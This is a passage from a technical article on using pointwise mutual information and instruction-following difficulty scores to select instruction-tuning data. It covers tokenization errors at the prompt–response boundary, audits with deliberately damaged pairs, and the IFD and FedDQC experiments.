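Refusals should have low summed differences for the reasons above, but their ratio of losses depends heavily on the scoring model. A chat model that has learned to refuse will give a refusal a high probability after a harmful prompt, so the ratio will be low. A base model may give more probability to an answer, or to more text of the same kind as the prompt, and the ratio could then be close to one or above it. A rule that discards pairs with a ratio above one would remove refusals that the developer wants to teach.

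A rare name can dominate the score if the prompt contains it. Suppose a surname has a negative log-likelihood of 12 nats without the prompt and 1 nat with it. Its first appearance in the response adds 11 nats to the summed difference, more than the refusal in the table could score in total. Later appearances add almost nothing, because even without the prompt the model can copy the name from earlier in the response. If the response invents a name for a fictional character, the name is about equally hard to predict with or without the prompt, so it adds little to the difference, as with a password.

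In code, keywords and closing brackets are easy to predict with or without the prompt. Most of the dependence on the prompt probably comes from function names, constants and other details that it specifies. *CodeACT* explains that a low IFD may mean either that the task is simple or that the instruction contains detailed information about the solution, so a difficult program can also have a low IFD if its specification is detailed.

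A response gets a higher PMI when its prompt predicts its language, and the increase is larger for less common languages. Suppose one pair in 1,000 is in Swahili and every response is in the language of its prompt. A Swahili response that ignores the question still has a PMI of about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because the prompt made it certain that the response would be in Swahili. If 90 percent of the data is in English, the same effect adds only about 0.1 nats for an English response. Scoring models also tend to predict less common languages poorly, which makes estimation errors larger.

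As with length, the simplest correction is to compare responses only with others of the same kind. Shen and colleagues did something similar for chip-design code, sorting the examples into 100 clusters by wording and program structure. They then took the examples with the highest IFD scores from each cluster, in proportion to its size, so that common designs were compared with each other and not with rare ones. Trained on the selected examples, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved an average of 44.1 percent of test problems on its first attempt, against 37.2 percent when trained on all the data. Shen and colleagues also removed programs that failed automated tests, so the improvement can't be credited to the clusters alone.

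The same approach works for refusals. One can set the number of refusals in the training data separately, and use the score only to choose which ones to include.

### The first token

All the problems so far would remain even if the ratio were computed perfectly. Tokenization, the step that divides text into tokens, can also cause errors in computing it. Most of these errors affect the first token of the response, so they matter most for short answers.

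Without a prompt, the model has no text from which to predict the response's first token. Many models were trained with a special token at the start of every text. If the scoring code inserts this token before the response, the model can estimate how likely the response is to begin a text. For models without such a token, the code may silently skip the response's first token, so L(y) covers one token fewer than L(y|x). If the model was trained on documents separated by an end-of-text token, the code can insert that token instead, since the model has often seen a new document follow it.

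The following invented log probabilities are for the three-token answer "Yes indeed."

| Token | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| indeed | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| . | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Total | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The correct summed difference is 1.5. An error of 5 nats on the first token changes every form of the score beyond recognition.

| How the answer was scored | Summed difference | Difference per token | Ratio of losses |
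|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| First token 5 nats too low without the prompt | 6.5 | 2.17 | 0.34 |
| First token 5 nats too low with the prompt | −3.5 | −1.17 | 1.73 |
| First token missing without the prompt | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| First token left out of both | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the error accounts for 5 of the 6.5 nats. In the third, the ratio of losses is well above one, so the usual rule would discard a good answer. In a 300-token response, a 5-nat error would change the difference per token by only 0.017 nats.

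Leaving the first token out of both conditions removes the error but also some of the signal. Here it halves the correct difference per token, because the prompt affected "Yes" most. Prompts commonly affect the first token most in short answers, where that token often decides between yes and no.

### Leading spaces

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Paris" with a space in front is a different token from "Paris" without one. The token with the space is normal after "Answer:" but unusual at the start of a text. Suppose the scoring code keeps the space when it removes the prompt, and the model assigns only 1 percent of its probability at the start of a text to tokens that begin with a space. The marginal log-likelihood of every response then falls by log 100, or 4.6 nats, regardless of its content.

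Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correct probability of a word from the probabilities of its tokens. For tokenizers that mark the start of a word with a space, except at the start of a text, the formula for the first word is

p(word) = p(its tokens) × P(next token begins a new word) / P(first token has no leading space)

The division removes the part of the loss that comes only from the required form of the token. By the same reasoning, dividing by the probability of a leading space instead would remove the 4.6 nats in the example. Giving the response the same form and the same preceding text in both conditions avoids the problem more easily.

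The middle factor in the formula corrects for words that begin with other words. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example of "I was a mat in France" and "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so the probability of "mat" includes the probability of "matron". The oddness of "mat" shows up only in the probability of the next word, "in", because "ron" was also possible there. Without this correction, the probabilities of all possible next words can add up to more than one.

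This affects scores for individual words much more than scores for whole responses. Correcting one word moves some of its probability to its neighbor, so the corrections cancel inside a response and only those at its two ends remain. Oh and Schuler note that the probability of a whole sequence changes only by the probability of the final space. Methods that select individual tokens are affected more, because they may keep "in" and drop "mat", which leaves corrections that don't cancel.

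Even for single words, the correction seems to have little practical effect. Both papers tested whether it helped model probabilities predict how long people take to read each word. Pimentel and Meister found small but consistent improvements, while Oh and Schuler found slightly worse predictions, partly on the same data. Oh and Schuler suggest that the two analyses differed in the other variables they included.

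A one-word response is an exception because it has no adjacent word whose score can offset the error. If the whole response is "mat", the score should also include the end-of-response marker, so that the probability of "mat" does not include that of "matron".

### Template markers

If a response is scored with its prompt inside a chat template, but without the prompt as bare text, the difference includes the effect of the template as well as that of the prompt. For example, the marker that ends the response might have a log probability of −0.1 after a complete answer inside the template, but −12 in bare text, where such markers hardly ever occur. Including the marker would then add 11.9 nats to the summed difference, far more than the correct score for the whole response "Yes indeed."

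The end marker is worth including when both conditions use the same template. Its probability measures how likely the model is to end the response there, which can depend on the prompt. For example, "Paris" is a complete reply to "What is the capital of France?" but not to a request for an essay about the city.

Templates can also add text without the user noticing. Some insert a default system message, a general instruction placed before the conversation, when the user provides none. Some treat an empty user turn differently from one with text, or add markers for a reasoning step in one mode but not another. It therefore helps to print and compare the full text that the model receives in each condition.

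### Responses that share a token with the prompt

Joining a prompt and a response can change how the tokenizer splits them. In code, a closing parenthesis followed by a colon is often a single token. If the prompt ends with the parenthesis and the response begins with the colon, tokenizing them separately produces two tokens that the model has rarely or never seen in that order. The model has in effect learned that a colon does not follow a lone parenthesis token, because the tokenizer would have merged the two. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls this the prompt boundary problem.

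*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect on a small Llama model with the phrase "natural language processing". When the prompt ends with "processin", the model gives the final "g" a probability of 0.002. Splitting the phrase there lowers its total log probability by about 17 nats, although the text is identical.

They then used seven tokenizers to count how many word boundaries in ordinary Chinese and German text, and how many boundaries after punctuation in ordinary code, fell inside a token. They also asked models to repeat a text, supplied the beginning of the repetition, and cut it off at one of these boundaries. The last column compares the log probability of the correct next token there with its value when the prompt ended at a token boundary.

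| Text | Boundaries inside a token | Average change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14–25% | −7.0 to −7.5 |
| German | 3–38% | −3.7 to −6.6 |
| Code | 16–68% | −2.3 to −7.5 |

The 5-nat error in the earlier example is therefore realistic. Larger models did no better, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

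In a log-ratio, this error usually makes a response look less dependent on its prompt, because the first token loses probability after the prompt but not at the start of a text, where it has nothing to merge with. Tokenizing the joined text as one string doesn't solve the problem, because a single token can then contain the end of the prompt and the start of the response. If the code assigns that token to the prompt, the conditional score omits the first character of the response while the marginal score includes it, and if the code assigns it to the response, the conditional score includes part of the prompt.

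Two common situations are mostly safe. Chat markers separate the prompt from the response, and ordinary tokens can't merge with them. In English, most tokenizers split text at spaces before forming tokens, and *SuperBPE* (2025) explains that no token can cross these splits. A prompt that ends with a space still causes a problem, because the space should have been part of the next token. Tokenizers that allow several words in one token, such as the one *SuperBPE* proposes, could cause the problem in ordinary English too. The riskiest combination is a base model scoring code or Chinese without a template.

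Most methods for repairing the boundary between prompt and response are designed for text generation. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model generate it again. ByteSampler, from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, considers every valid way of splitting the end of the prompt. In the repetition test with Qwen3-32B, token healing raised accuracy from 15 to 99 percent in Chinese but only from 16 to 83 percent in German, while ByteSampler reached 100 percent in both. For scoring existing responses, adding a separator that can't merge with the prompt or the response is simpler. A line break may not be enough, since some tokenizers merge it with the punctuation before it.

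A scored passage that ends partway through a token can cause the same trouble. Xu and colleagues found that after "natural language", the model gave "processing" a probability of 0.79 and the cut-off "processin" only 0.00001. Anyone who scores only the opening of each response can avoid this by cutting it after a fixed number of tokens rather than characters.

### A scoring procedure

The following steps avoid most of these errors:

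1. Tokenize the response once, with its end marker, and use exactly the same tokens in both conditions. The formula in *Dual-objective Language Models* does this, scoring the same tokens after the full question and after "Answer:".
2. Use the same template and system message in both conditions, and make the text just before the response identical. The cues that Holtzman and colleagues used, such as "because", mostly meet the last condition, since they were usually the ending of the full prompt.
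3. Join the response to each context as text, tokenize the result, and check that the response still has the same tokens. If it doesn't, add a separator or set the pair aside.
4. Count the scored tokens in each condition. If the counts differ, the code has probably dropped the first token from one of them.
5. Compute the score with and without the first token, and report both. Also report how many pairs a filter would keep under one version and discard under the other.

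The first token may depend on the prompt, so a large gap between the two scores does not prove an error. If nearly every response has a similar gap, whatever its content, the cause is more likely a space, a marker or a missing start token. One-token answers have no second score if the end marker is also left out, so it is safer to rank them separately from longer responses.

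## Checking whether the score detects relevance

A log-ratio computed without these errors can still fail to separate responses that answer their prompts from responses that don't. One can check this before training by scoring pairs with a known PMI or a known fault. Comparing the scores of two models is easier but less informative.

### Pairs with a known PMI

Guo and colleagues tested PMIScore, their measure of engagement in dialogue, on pairs from a distribution they invented, so that they would know each pair's true PMI. They wrote 20 prompts and 20 responses and assigned a probability to each of the 400 combinations, which fixes the PMI of every pair. They then sampled 5,000 pairs and had a language model paraphrase them. Paraphrasing leaves the true PMI unchanged if the model rewords the prompt and the response separately and no two originals could produce the same text.

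The check used three distributions of prompts and responses. In the diagonal distribution, each prompt mostly goes with its own response. In the block distribution, prompts on the same topic share a group of responses. In the independent distribution, prompts and responses are unrelated, so the true PMI is zero.

PMIScore doesn't use token probabilities. A language model turns each pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network learns to turn the embedding into a positive number D. Training makes this difference as large as possible:

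(average of log D over real pairs) − (average of D over mismatched pairs)

A pair with probability p among the real pairs and q among the mismatched ones contributes p log D − q D, which is largest when D = p / q. Mismatched pairs combine prompts and responses at random, so q = p(x) p(y) and the optimal log D is the PMI.

Guo and colleagues compared PMIScore with four other estimators. MINE and InfoNCE train the same kind of network with different objectives. KDE estimates the density of real and mismatched pairs around each embedding. MEEP prompts a language model to rate the response. The table gives results with the largest embedding model, Qwen3-8B. Correlations are between estimated and true PMI, and errors are mean squared errors.

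| Estimator | Block, correlation | Block, error | Diagonal, correlation | Diagonal, error | Independent, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.811 | 0.34 | 0.659 | 1.77 | 0.25 |
| MINE | 0.808 | 0.40 | 0.637 | 7.80 | 5.93 |
| InfoNCE | 0.750 | 0.70 | 0.598 | 2.40 | 3.55 |
| KDE | 0.632 | 2.53 | 0.594 | 5.12 | 4.73 |
| MEEP | 0.191 | 2.79 | 0.321 | 5.23 | 1.25 |

MINE ranks pairs almost as well as PMIScore, but on the diagonal data its squared error is more than four times as large. On the independent data its typical error is 2.4 nats, so its scores indicate dependence where there is none. A filter might work about equally well with either estimator, but weights would be worse with MINE. InfoNCE's objective doesn't change if every score for one prompt rises by the same amount, so nothing in training makes its scores comparable across prompts.

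The results also depend on the embedding model. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, PMIScore's correlation on the block data was only 0.470. More importantly, the five estimators don't include the log-ratio of token probabilities, even though Guo and colleagues argue that these probabilities reflect a model's general habits more than the conversation at hand. Anyone who plans to use the log-ratio could repeat the experiment with it, since the data is easy to make.

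*PromptNCE* takes the true PMI from human answers instead. In Words, people saw a cue word and gave the first word that came to mind. In GoEmotions, raters chose emotions for Reddit comments. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Counting their answers gives both p(y|x) and p(y), so the estimate of each can be checked separately. To estimate p(y|x), the method asks a language model to divide probability among a few candidate answers and an "other" category, so that the listed candidates don't receive all of it.

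The table gives rank correlations for Claude Sonnet 4 on 500 pairs per dataset. The column for rarity alone shows the correlations when pairs are ranked by how rare the answer is in the human data, regardless of the prompt.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Estimated conditional against true conditional | Estimated PMI against true PMI | PMI with the true marginal substituted | Rarity alone against true PMI |
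|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10,469 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GoEmotions | 28 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ChaosNLI | 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 | about 0.78 | −0.03 |

On Words, the estimated marginal causes most of the error, since replacing it with the true marginal raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. On GoEmotions, both the marginal and conditional estimates contribute to the error, since the correlation is still only 0.65 with the true marginal. On ChaosNLI, the remaining error comes from the conditional estimate.

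The last column shows that on Words, a ranking that ignores the prompt agrees with true PMI better than the full estimator does. An estimator can therefore correlate well with PMI because it detects rare answers, even if it captures little about which answers people give to which cues. Reports of the score's correlation with PMI should always include the correlation for rarity alone.

*PromptNCE* also tested token probabilities as estimates of the conditional. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.24 on Words, 0.16 on GoEmotions and 0.15 on ChaosNLI. With the 70-billion-parameter version, they were 0.43, 0.26 and 0.55. The larger model therefore did considerably better, at least for these very short answers.

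### Pairs with known errors

Real alignment data has no known PMI, but people can often tell which examples are wrong. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, developed a version of the log-ratio for classification data, where the response is a label. They fine-tune a model twice. One copy learns to predict the label from the input, and the other learns to predict it from an empty input, so it can only learn how common each label is. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of a held-out example is

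PVI = log₂ p(label | input, first copy) − log₂ p(label | empty input, second copy)

The V in PVI stands for the family of models, such as all fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model. PVI measures the information that this family can use. Encrypting every input would leave the mutual information between inputs and labels unchanged, but a model that can't decrypt them could use almost none of it. PVI arguably suits data selection better than PMI, because the model being trained can only learn from information it can use.

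Ethayarajh and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring examples in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled in the same three ways as ChaosNLI. In one example, the first sentence describes a laughing woman and the second says she is not laughing, but the pair is labeled as one in which the second follows from the first. Its PVI is −7.9 bits, so the label was about 240 times less probable with the sentences than without them.

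Another example in the same list scored −8.7 bits, although its label is correct. The first sentence describes women enjoying table tennis and the second says they are playing ping pong. BERT evidently failed to connect the two names. A very low score is therefore a good reason for a person to check an example, but not enough to discard it automatically. The list contains only the ten lowest scores, so it doesn't show what share of all labeling errors have very low scores.

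Ethayarajh and colleagues then tested what the high scores depend on. They shuffled the words in each SNLI example and fine-tuned BERT again. The average PVI for each label was still 92 to 95 percent of its original value. When they removed the first sentence, it was still about half. The SNLI task is to judge how two sentences relate, so much of the score must come from shortcuts, such as words that writers tended to use when asked for a contradiction. PVI can therefore help find wrong labels even when it depends on features that are irrelevant to the task.

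Deliberate errors give a cleaner test because the experimenter knows where they all are. *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2025) flipped labels at random. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20 to 50 percent, the estimated mutual information fell from 1.22 to 0.53. This shows that the average score responds to errors. Filtering also requires individual mislabeled examples to score clearly below correct ones.

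Errors in free text are harder to define than flipped labels. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, worked with peer reviews of research papers. Their score, GEM, is a log-ratio that measures how much one review raises the likelihood of another review of the same paper. Two reviews can raise each other's likelihood just because they share a style or a topic, so a language model first rewrites both in a standard style. A second version, GEM-S, also removes the effect of the topic by including the paper's abstract in both conditions:

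log p(review 2 | review 1, abstract) − log p(review 2 | abstract)

Only these two of the measures the researchers compared fell significantly after every kind of damage to a review's content. When the researchers added meaningless sentences to every review, these two didn't rise significantly, but all the others did, including GPT-4o's direct ratings.

*PromptNCE* reports a much worse result for the same kind of score. A teacher wrote summaries of what 100 programming students understood, and the test compared how well each summary and a generic one that could describe anyone predicted the student's own code. GEM, computed with an 8-billion-parameter model, scored the teacher's summary higher in only 27.3 percent of comparisons for code the teacher had seen, and in 18.4 percent for later code. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the *PromptNCE* method reached 88.0 and 73.5 percent. Both summaries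 are scored against the same code, so the marginal likelihood cancels and the error must come from the conditional likelihood.

There is also some evidence that PMI can filter out bad replies but can hardly choose among good ones. In *Human-like informative conversations* (2021), people compared the reply with the highest PMI to a random alternative. They preferred the highest-PMI reply 74 percent of the time when the alternative came from the lower half of the PMI ranking, but only 52 percent of the time when it came from the upper half.

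### Agreement between scoring models

Li and colleagues proposed *Superfiltering* to save computation. If a small model ranks examples much as a large one does, it can do the scoring instead. They computed IFD, as a ratio of perplexities, with four small models and with LLaMA2-7B, the model they meant to train. The table gives each small model's rank correlation with LLaMA2-7B, followed by the share of selected examples the two have in common when each selects 5 percent of the data.

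| Scoring model | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.68, 28% | 0.79, 24% | 0.80, 42% |
| GPT-2-large (774 million) | 0.68, 26% | 0.82, 21% | 0.85, 44% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.69, 27% | 0.82, 18% | 0.86, 44% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 0.80, 38% | 0.88, 33% | 0.89, 52% |

Two random selections would share 5 percent, so the models agree far more than they would by chance. But the overlap can be only 18 percent even when the correlation is 0.82. Many high-IFD examples probably have nearly equal scores, so small differences between models reorder them. For someone who keeps 5 percent of the data, the overlap is more useful than the correlation, which mostly describes examples that the filter would discard.

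A small model's selection can be useful even when it overlaps little with a large model's. On Alpaca, GPT-2's 5 percent shared just 28 percent of its examples with LLaMA2-7B's selection. The model trained on GPT-2's selection still scored 1.133 against a model trained on all the data, where 1 means as many wins as losses. LLaMA2-7B's own selection worked better, scoring 1.303.

A newer check used a different score, based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model uses each earlier token. *TRIM* (2025) compared a 70-million-parameter scoring model with a 7-billion-parameter one. LLaMA2-7B performed about equally well when trained on the data selected by either model. On mathematics benchmarks related to the target data, it averaged 48.25 with the smaller model's selection and 48.05 with the larger model's. On less closely related benchmarks, the averages were 51.39 and 52.00.

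Agreement also depends on the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between different models' PVI estimates on SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They attribute this to the models finding less usable information in CoLA, so that noise makes up more of each estimate. Estimates also change with training time. On SNLI, the same model's estimates from the first and tenth passes over the training data correlated at about 0.75 to 0.77.

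Agreement of this kind shows that a score is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results, but not that it is valid, meaning that it measures relevance. In *PromptNCE*, for example, GPT-5.2 estimated the conditional probabilities of 50 word pairs ten times. The ten rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another but only about 0.43 with the human answers. Averaging all ten estimates raised the correlation with the human answers to just 0.44.

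An example with invented numbers shows why averaging hardly helps. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true relevance, a bias shared by all the models, and the model's own noise, all uncorrelated. If their variances are 1, 3 and 1, two models' scores correlate at (1 + 3) / 5, or 0.80, but each correlates with relevance at only 1 / √5, or 0.45. Averaging over many models removes the noise but not the shared bias, so the correlation with relevance can't rise above 1 / √4, or 0.50.

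Language models are likely to share biases. Li and colleagues suggest that small and large models agree because they learned from similar text. In their IFD rankings of Alpaca, "write story" was the most common task in the top 5 percent for both models, with 119 examples for LLaMA2-7B and 117 for GPT-2. The most common task in the bottom 5 percent was "rewrite sentence", with 140 examples for LLaMA2-7B and 124 for GPT-2.

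A rewritten sentence repeats most of its prompt, so the prompt makes it much easier to predict, whether or not the rewriting is good. A story can go in many directions, so the prompt may help little in predicting even a good one. Two models' scores could therefore agree closely just because both models score rewritten sentences higher than stories.

Disagreement between two models' scores is more informative than agreement. If the scores correlate at 0.40 and their errors are unrelated, they can't both correlate with relevance at more than √0.40, or about 0.63. A low correlation is therefore enough reason to distrust at least one of the scores. If the correlation is high, we still have to test whether the scores measure relevance.

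### An audit before training

The following audit needs about 200 pairs from the dataset that a person has confirmed are good. The auditor alters each pair in several ways that make it worse, then scores every version. The audit measures how often the original outscores the altered version and how many altered versions would pass the planned cutoff. With 200 pairs, a result of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

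The table uses invented numbers for one pair. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" and the correct response is "Boil the egg for six minutes." The score is the summed difference.

| Version | log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | −8 | −22 | 14 |
| Same response after "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" | −27 | −22 | −5 |
| Same response after a question about a hard yolk | −7.5 | −22 | 14.5 |
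| "Boil the egg for thirty minutes." | −9.5 | −24.5 | 15 |
| The prompt repeated as the response | −12 | −38 | 26 |
| 150 tokens about eggs that never give a time | −300 | −330 | 30 |

This score passes the test with a random prompt easily and fails all the others.

**Swapping prompts at random** is a weak test of whether a score detects relevance. Almost any score should pass, and one that doesn't probably has a coding error. On real English dialogues, PMIScore with Qwen3-8B ranked true responses above mostly random ones with probability 0.952, but its rank correlation with human ratings of relevance was 0.467. With Phi-4-mini embeddings instead, PMIScore separated the responses better than KDE did (0.922 against 0.881) but agreed less with the human ratings (0.407 against 0.482).

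The average score of all the randomly swapped pairs can also reveal a poor estimate of the marginal. True PMI averaged over random pairings is never positive, and in the earlier table of 100 exchanges it averages −0.70. If the swapped pairs average well above zero, the stand-in for the marginal assigns responses too little probability. Comparing one response's original and swapped scores can't reveal this, because log p(y) is the same in both.

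One test keeps the response but swaps in a closely related prompt, which shares the original's topic and most of its wording but requires a different response. In the example, the new prompt could ask about a hard yolk, which needs more than six minutes. "How do I get a runny yolk?" would be a poor choice because six minutes is still a reasonable answer. A language model can write the new prompts, as one did for Kadasi and colleagues' score, but a person should check that the response no longer fits. Because the response stays the same, its marginal likelihood does too, so a failure comes from the conditional likelihood. A better marginal won't fix it, but a larger scoring model might.

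The check should also include wrong answers on the right topic. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) gives useful criteria for these answers. They should resemble the prompt in content, contain at least one error that makes them inappropriate, be hard for current models to reject, and cover the kinds of errors that occur naturally. Changing only one fact keeps length and style constant. For responses that express a judgment, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reverse the verdict but keep the structure and vocabulary in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*.

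In the example, "thirty" is less probable than "six" with or without the prompt. The wrong answer still scores higher because changing the number lowers log p(y) by 2.5 but log p(y|x) by only 1.5. Conditional likelihood alone would have ranked the correct answer higher. Even exact PMI can fail this step, because it measures association, not truth. The remedy is to check correctness separately, using a person, a stronger model or, for code, an automated test.

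The check should also include answers that copy the prompt. One version should repeat the prompt word for word, and another should reuse its distinctive words in a reply that doesn't address it. For the second kind, *DRE* (2025) gives instructions to choose words from the conversation, leaving out common ones such as "you" and "are", and use them or closely related words in an irrelevant reply.

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) tested models trained to classify replies as relevant or irrelevant. The models distinguished relevant replies from random ones very well, but they misclassified most of the irrelevant replies that people had written to share words with the prompt. Those models didn't use the log-ratio, which is even more likely to favor copies because a copy identifies its prompt almost perfectly. If copies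 score above the original responses, one can remove responses that share long runs of words with their prompts, or score only the tokens that don't appear in the prompt. Both remedies need exceptions for tasks such as editing or translating code, where a good response repeats much of its prompt.

The score may predict relevance only because it tracks the length or rarity of the response. To check this, one can have people rate the relevance of a random sample of pairs from the actual dataset, including bad pairs. One then computes the rank correlation of the ratings with the score, with the number of tokens in the response, and with −log p(y), which measures rarity. If length or rarity predicts the ratings as well as the score does, conditioning on the prompt may add nothing. Repeating the calculation among responses of similar length shows whether the score still predicts relevance.

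Xu, Lu and colleagues test the score more directly by appending the same empty sentences to every response and checking whether the average score rises. Suppose a 50-token response has a summed difference of 25, and 50 tokens of filler add nothing to it. The difference per token then falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and the ratio of perplexities rises from 0.61 to 0.78. Padding would therefore make the response less likely to pass a filter that keeps strong dependence and more likely to pass one that keeps high IFD scores.

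Human ratings can't replace these alterations. Across tests on peer review, summarization and question answering, Xu, Lu and colleagues found that a language model's scores for responses agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. Scores based on mutual information resisted manipulation better. The responses they tested came with reference answers, which most alignment data lacks. Their rule also counts a score as robust if its average doesn't rise significantly, so a small sample makes passing easier. Reporting the size of the change with its margin of error is safer than reporting only a pass.

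## Deciding whether to keep high or low scores

Even if a score passes the audit, it doesn't show which pairs to keep. Li and colleagues use IFD to favor pairs whose prompts help least, while Du and colleagues use their alignment score to favor pairs whose prompts help most. Both report results that match or beat training on all the data.

### Weak dependence: the IFD experiments

Li and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a base model that had not been trained to answer prompts. To prepare it for scoring, they grouped the prompts in Alpaca into 100 clusters by meaning, took ten pairs from each, and trained the model once on these 1,000 pairs. They then used it to score the whole collection and dropped pairs with an IFD above one. Of those that remained, they took the highest-scoring pairs, about 2,600 or 5 percent of the data, and trained a new model on them.

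Three people compared this model's responses to 100 prompts with those of the official Alpaca model, which was trained on all 52,002 pairs. By majority vote, the new model won 49 comparisons, tied 25 and lost 26. In the same test on WizardLM, the model trained on 10 percent of the data had a much smaller lead, with 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses.

On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the score rose from 26.46 to 34.74. The MMLU score fell from 41.73 to 36.51. The table also includes two other subsets of Alpaca. The average covers MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

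| Training data | Average | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 50.21 | 42.65 | 41.73 | 39.55 |
| 5 percent with the highest IFD | 52.06 | 53.92 | 36.51 | 38.33 |
| Random 5 percent | 50.61 | 53.52 | 32.90 | 36.67 |
| 5 percent with the lowest IFD | 50.77 | 53.92 | 34.83 | 35.25 |

MMLU scores fell for all three small subsets, but fell least for the subset with the highest IFD, so the drop probably came from using less data. The gain on ARC can't be attributed to IFD either, since a random 5 percent did almost as well. Whether MMLU falls also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, MMLU rose from 54.05 to 55.65.

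Human judges preferred the high-IFD model to the low-IFD one by 87 wins to 5, with 8 ties. It also beat the random-subset model, with 58 wins and 19 losses. Yet the low-IFD model's benchmark average was no worse than the random-subset model's. Low-IFD pairs in Alpaca mostly ask for small edits to a sentence, so a model trained on them may have learned to give very brief responses. Brevity would hurt it badly when people judge open-ended replies but hardly at all on multiple-choice tests.

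Selecting for high IFD also worked less well for some kinds of prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the selected Alpaca data won 21 percent of comparisons on WizardLM's mathematics prompts and lost 42 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that models of this size are weak at mathematics and coding and need more examples of both.

The choice of scoring model also affected the results. Even when the scorer had trained on no practice pairs, selecting 10 percent of the data beat using all of it. Training the scorer on 100 pairs added little, 300 gave a clear gain, and more didn't help further. Too much training made the selection worse. Data selected by the official Alpaca model scored 0.968 to 1.005, where 1 means as many wins as losses against full-data training, compared with 1.050 to 1.097 for the briefly trained scorer. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between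 a fully trained model and the raw one. Memorization could also be responsible, because the official model had already trained on every response it was scoring.

### Strong dependence: the FedDQC experiments

Du and colleagues took about 8,000 pairs from each of several specialized collections and divided them among five simulated owners. To imitate poor data, they swapped the responses of half the pairs, so that each of these prompts had the answer to a different question. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. At each stage of their full method, the current model scores the pairs it hasn't trained on, then trains on the highest-scoring group.

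The table covers PubMedQA (yes-or-no questions about medical studies), AQUA-RAT (algebra problems), and FiQA (financial questions). FiQA results are win rates against a model trained on the original data, so that model's row has no FiQA entry.

| Training data | PubMedQA accuracy | AQUA-RAT accuracy | FiQA win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, nothing swapped | 0.750 | 0.299 | – |
| Half swapped, no filter | 0.681 | 0.205 | 0.266 |
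| Filtered by IFD, random order | 0.714 | 0.244 | 0.622 |
| Filtered by alignment, random order | 0.725 | 0.252 | 0.690 |
| Filtered by alignment, lowest first | 0.718 | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Filtered by alignment, highest first (full method) | 0.751 | 0.290 | 0.721 |

On PubMedQA, the full method recovered all the performance lost to the swaps. Filtering contributed 0.044 of the 0.070 gain over no filter, and ordering contributed the other 0.026. Ordering made up a larger share of the advantage over IFD, 0.026 of 0.037. The remaining 0.011 could be due to chance, even on a test of 1,000 questions.

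A measure of dependence should also detect swapped responses better than any other fault. Du and colleagues tried other ways of damaging half the PubMedQA responses and got the following accuracies.

| Damage | No filter | IFD | FedDQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 0.681 | 0.714 | 0.751 |
| Tokens deleted | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.710 |
| Responses cut short | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.741 |
| Tokens substituted | 0.720 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
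| Noise added | 0.734 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| A mixture | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.731 |

FedDQC gained much less on the other kinds of damage, and only 0.003 on noise. IFD did worse than no filter on four of the six. A truncated or garbled response still depends on its prompt, so neither score is likely to flag it.

One experiment used real conversations between people and ChatGPT, none of them artificially corrupted. Keeping 70 percent of them raised the score on MT-bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 4.475 to 4.600 when IFD selected the conversations and to 4.780 when FedDQC did.

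### Which end of the IFD scale FedDQC kept

These results would directly test the two policies if Du and colleagues kept the highest IFD scores, as Li and colleagues do. Du and colleagues write that they kept the "high-score data" for every measure, but they don't say whether a high score meant a high or a low IFD.

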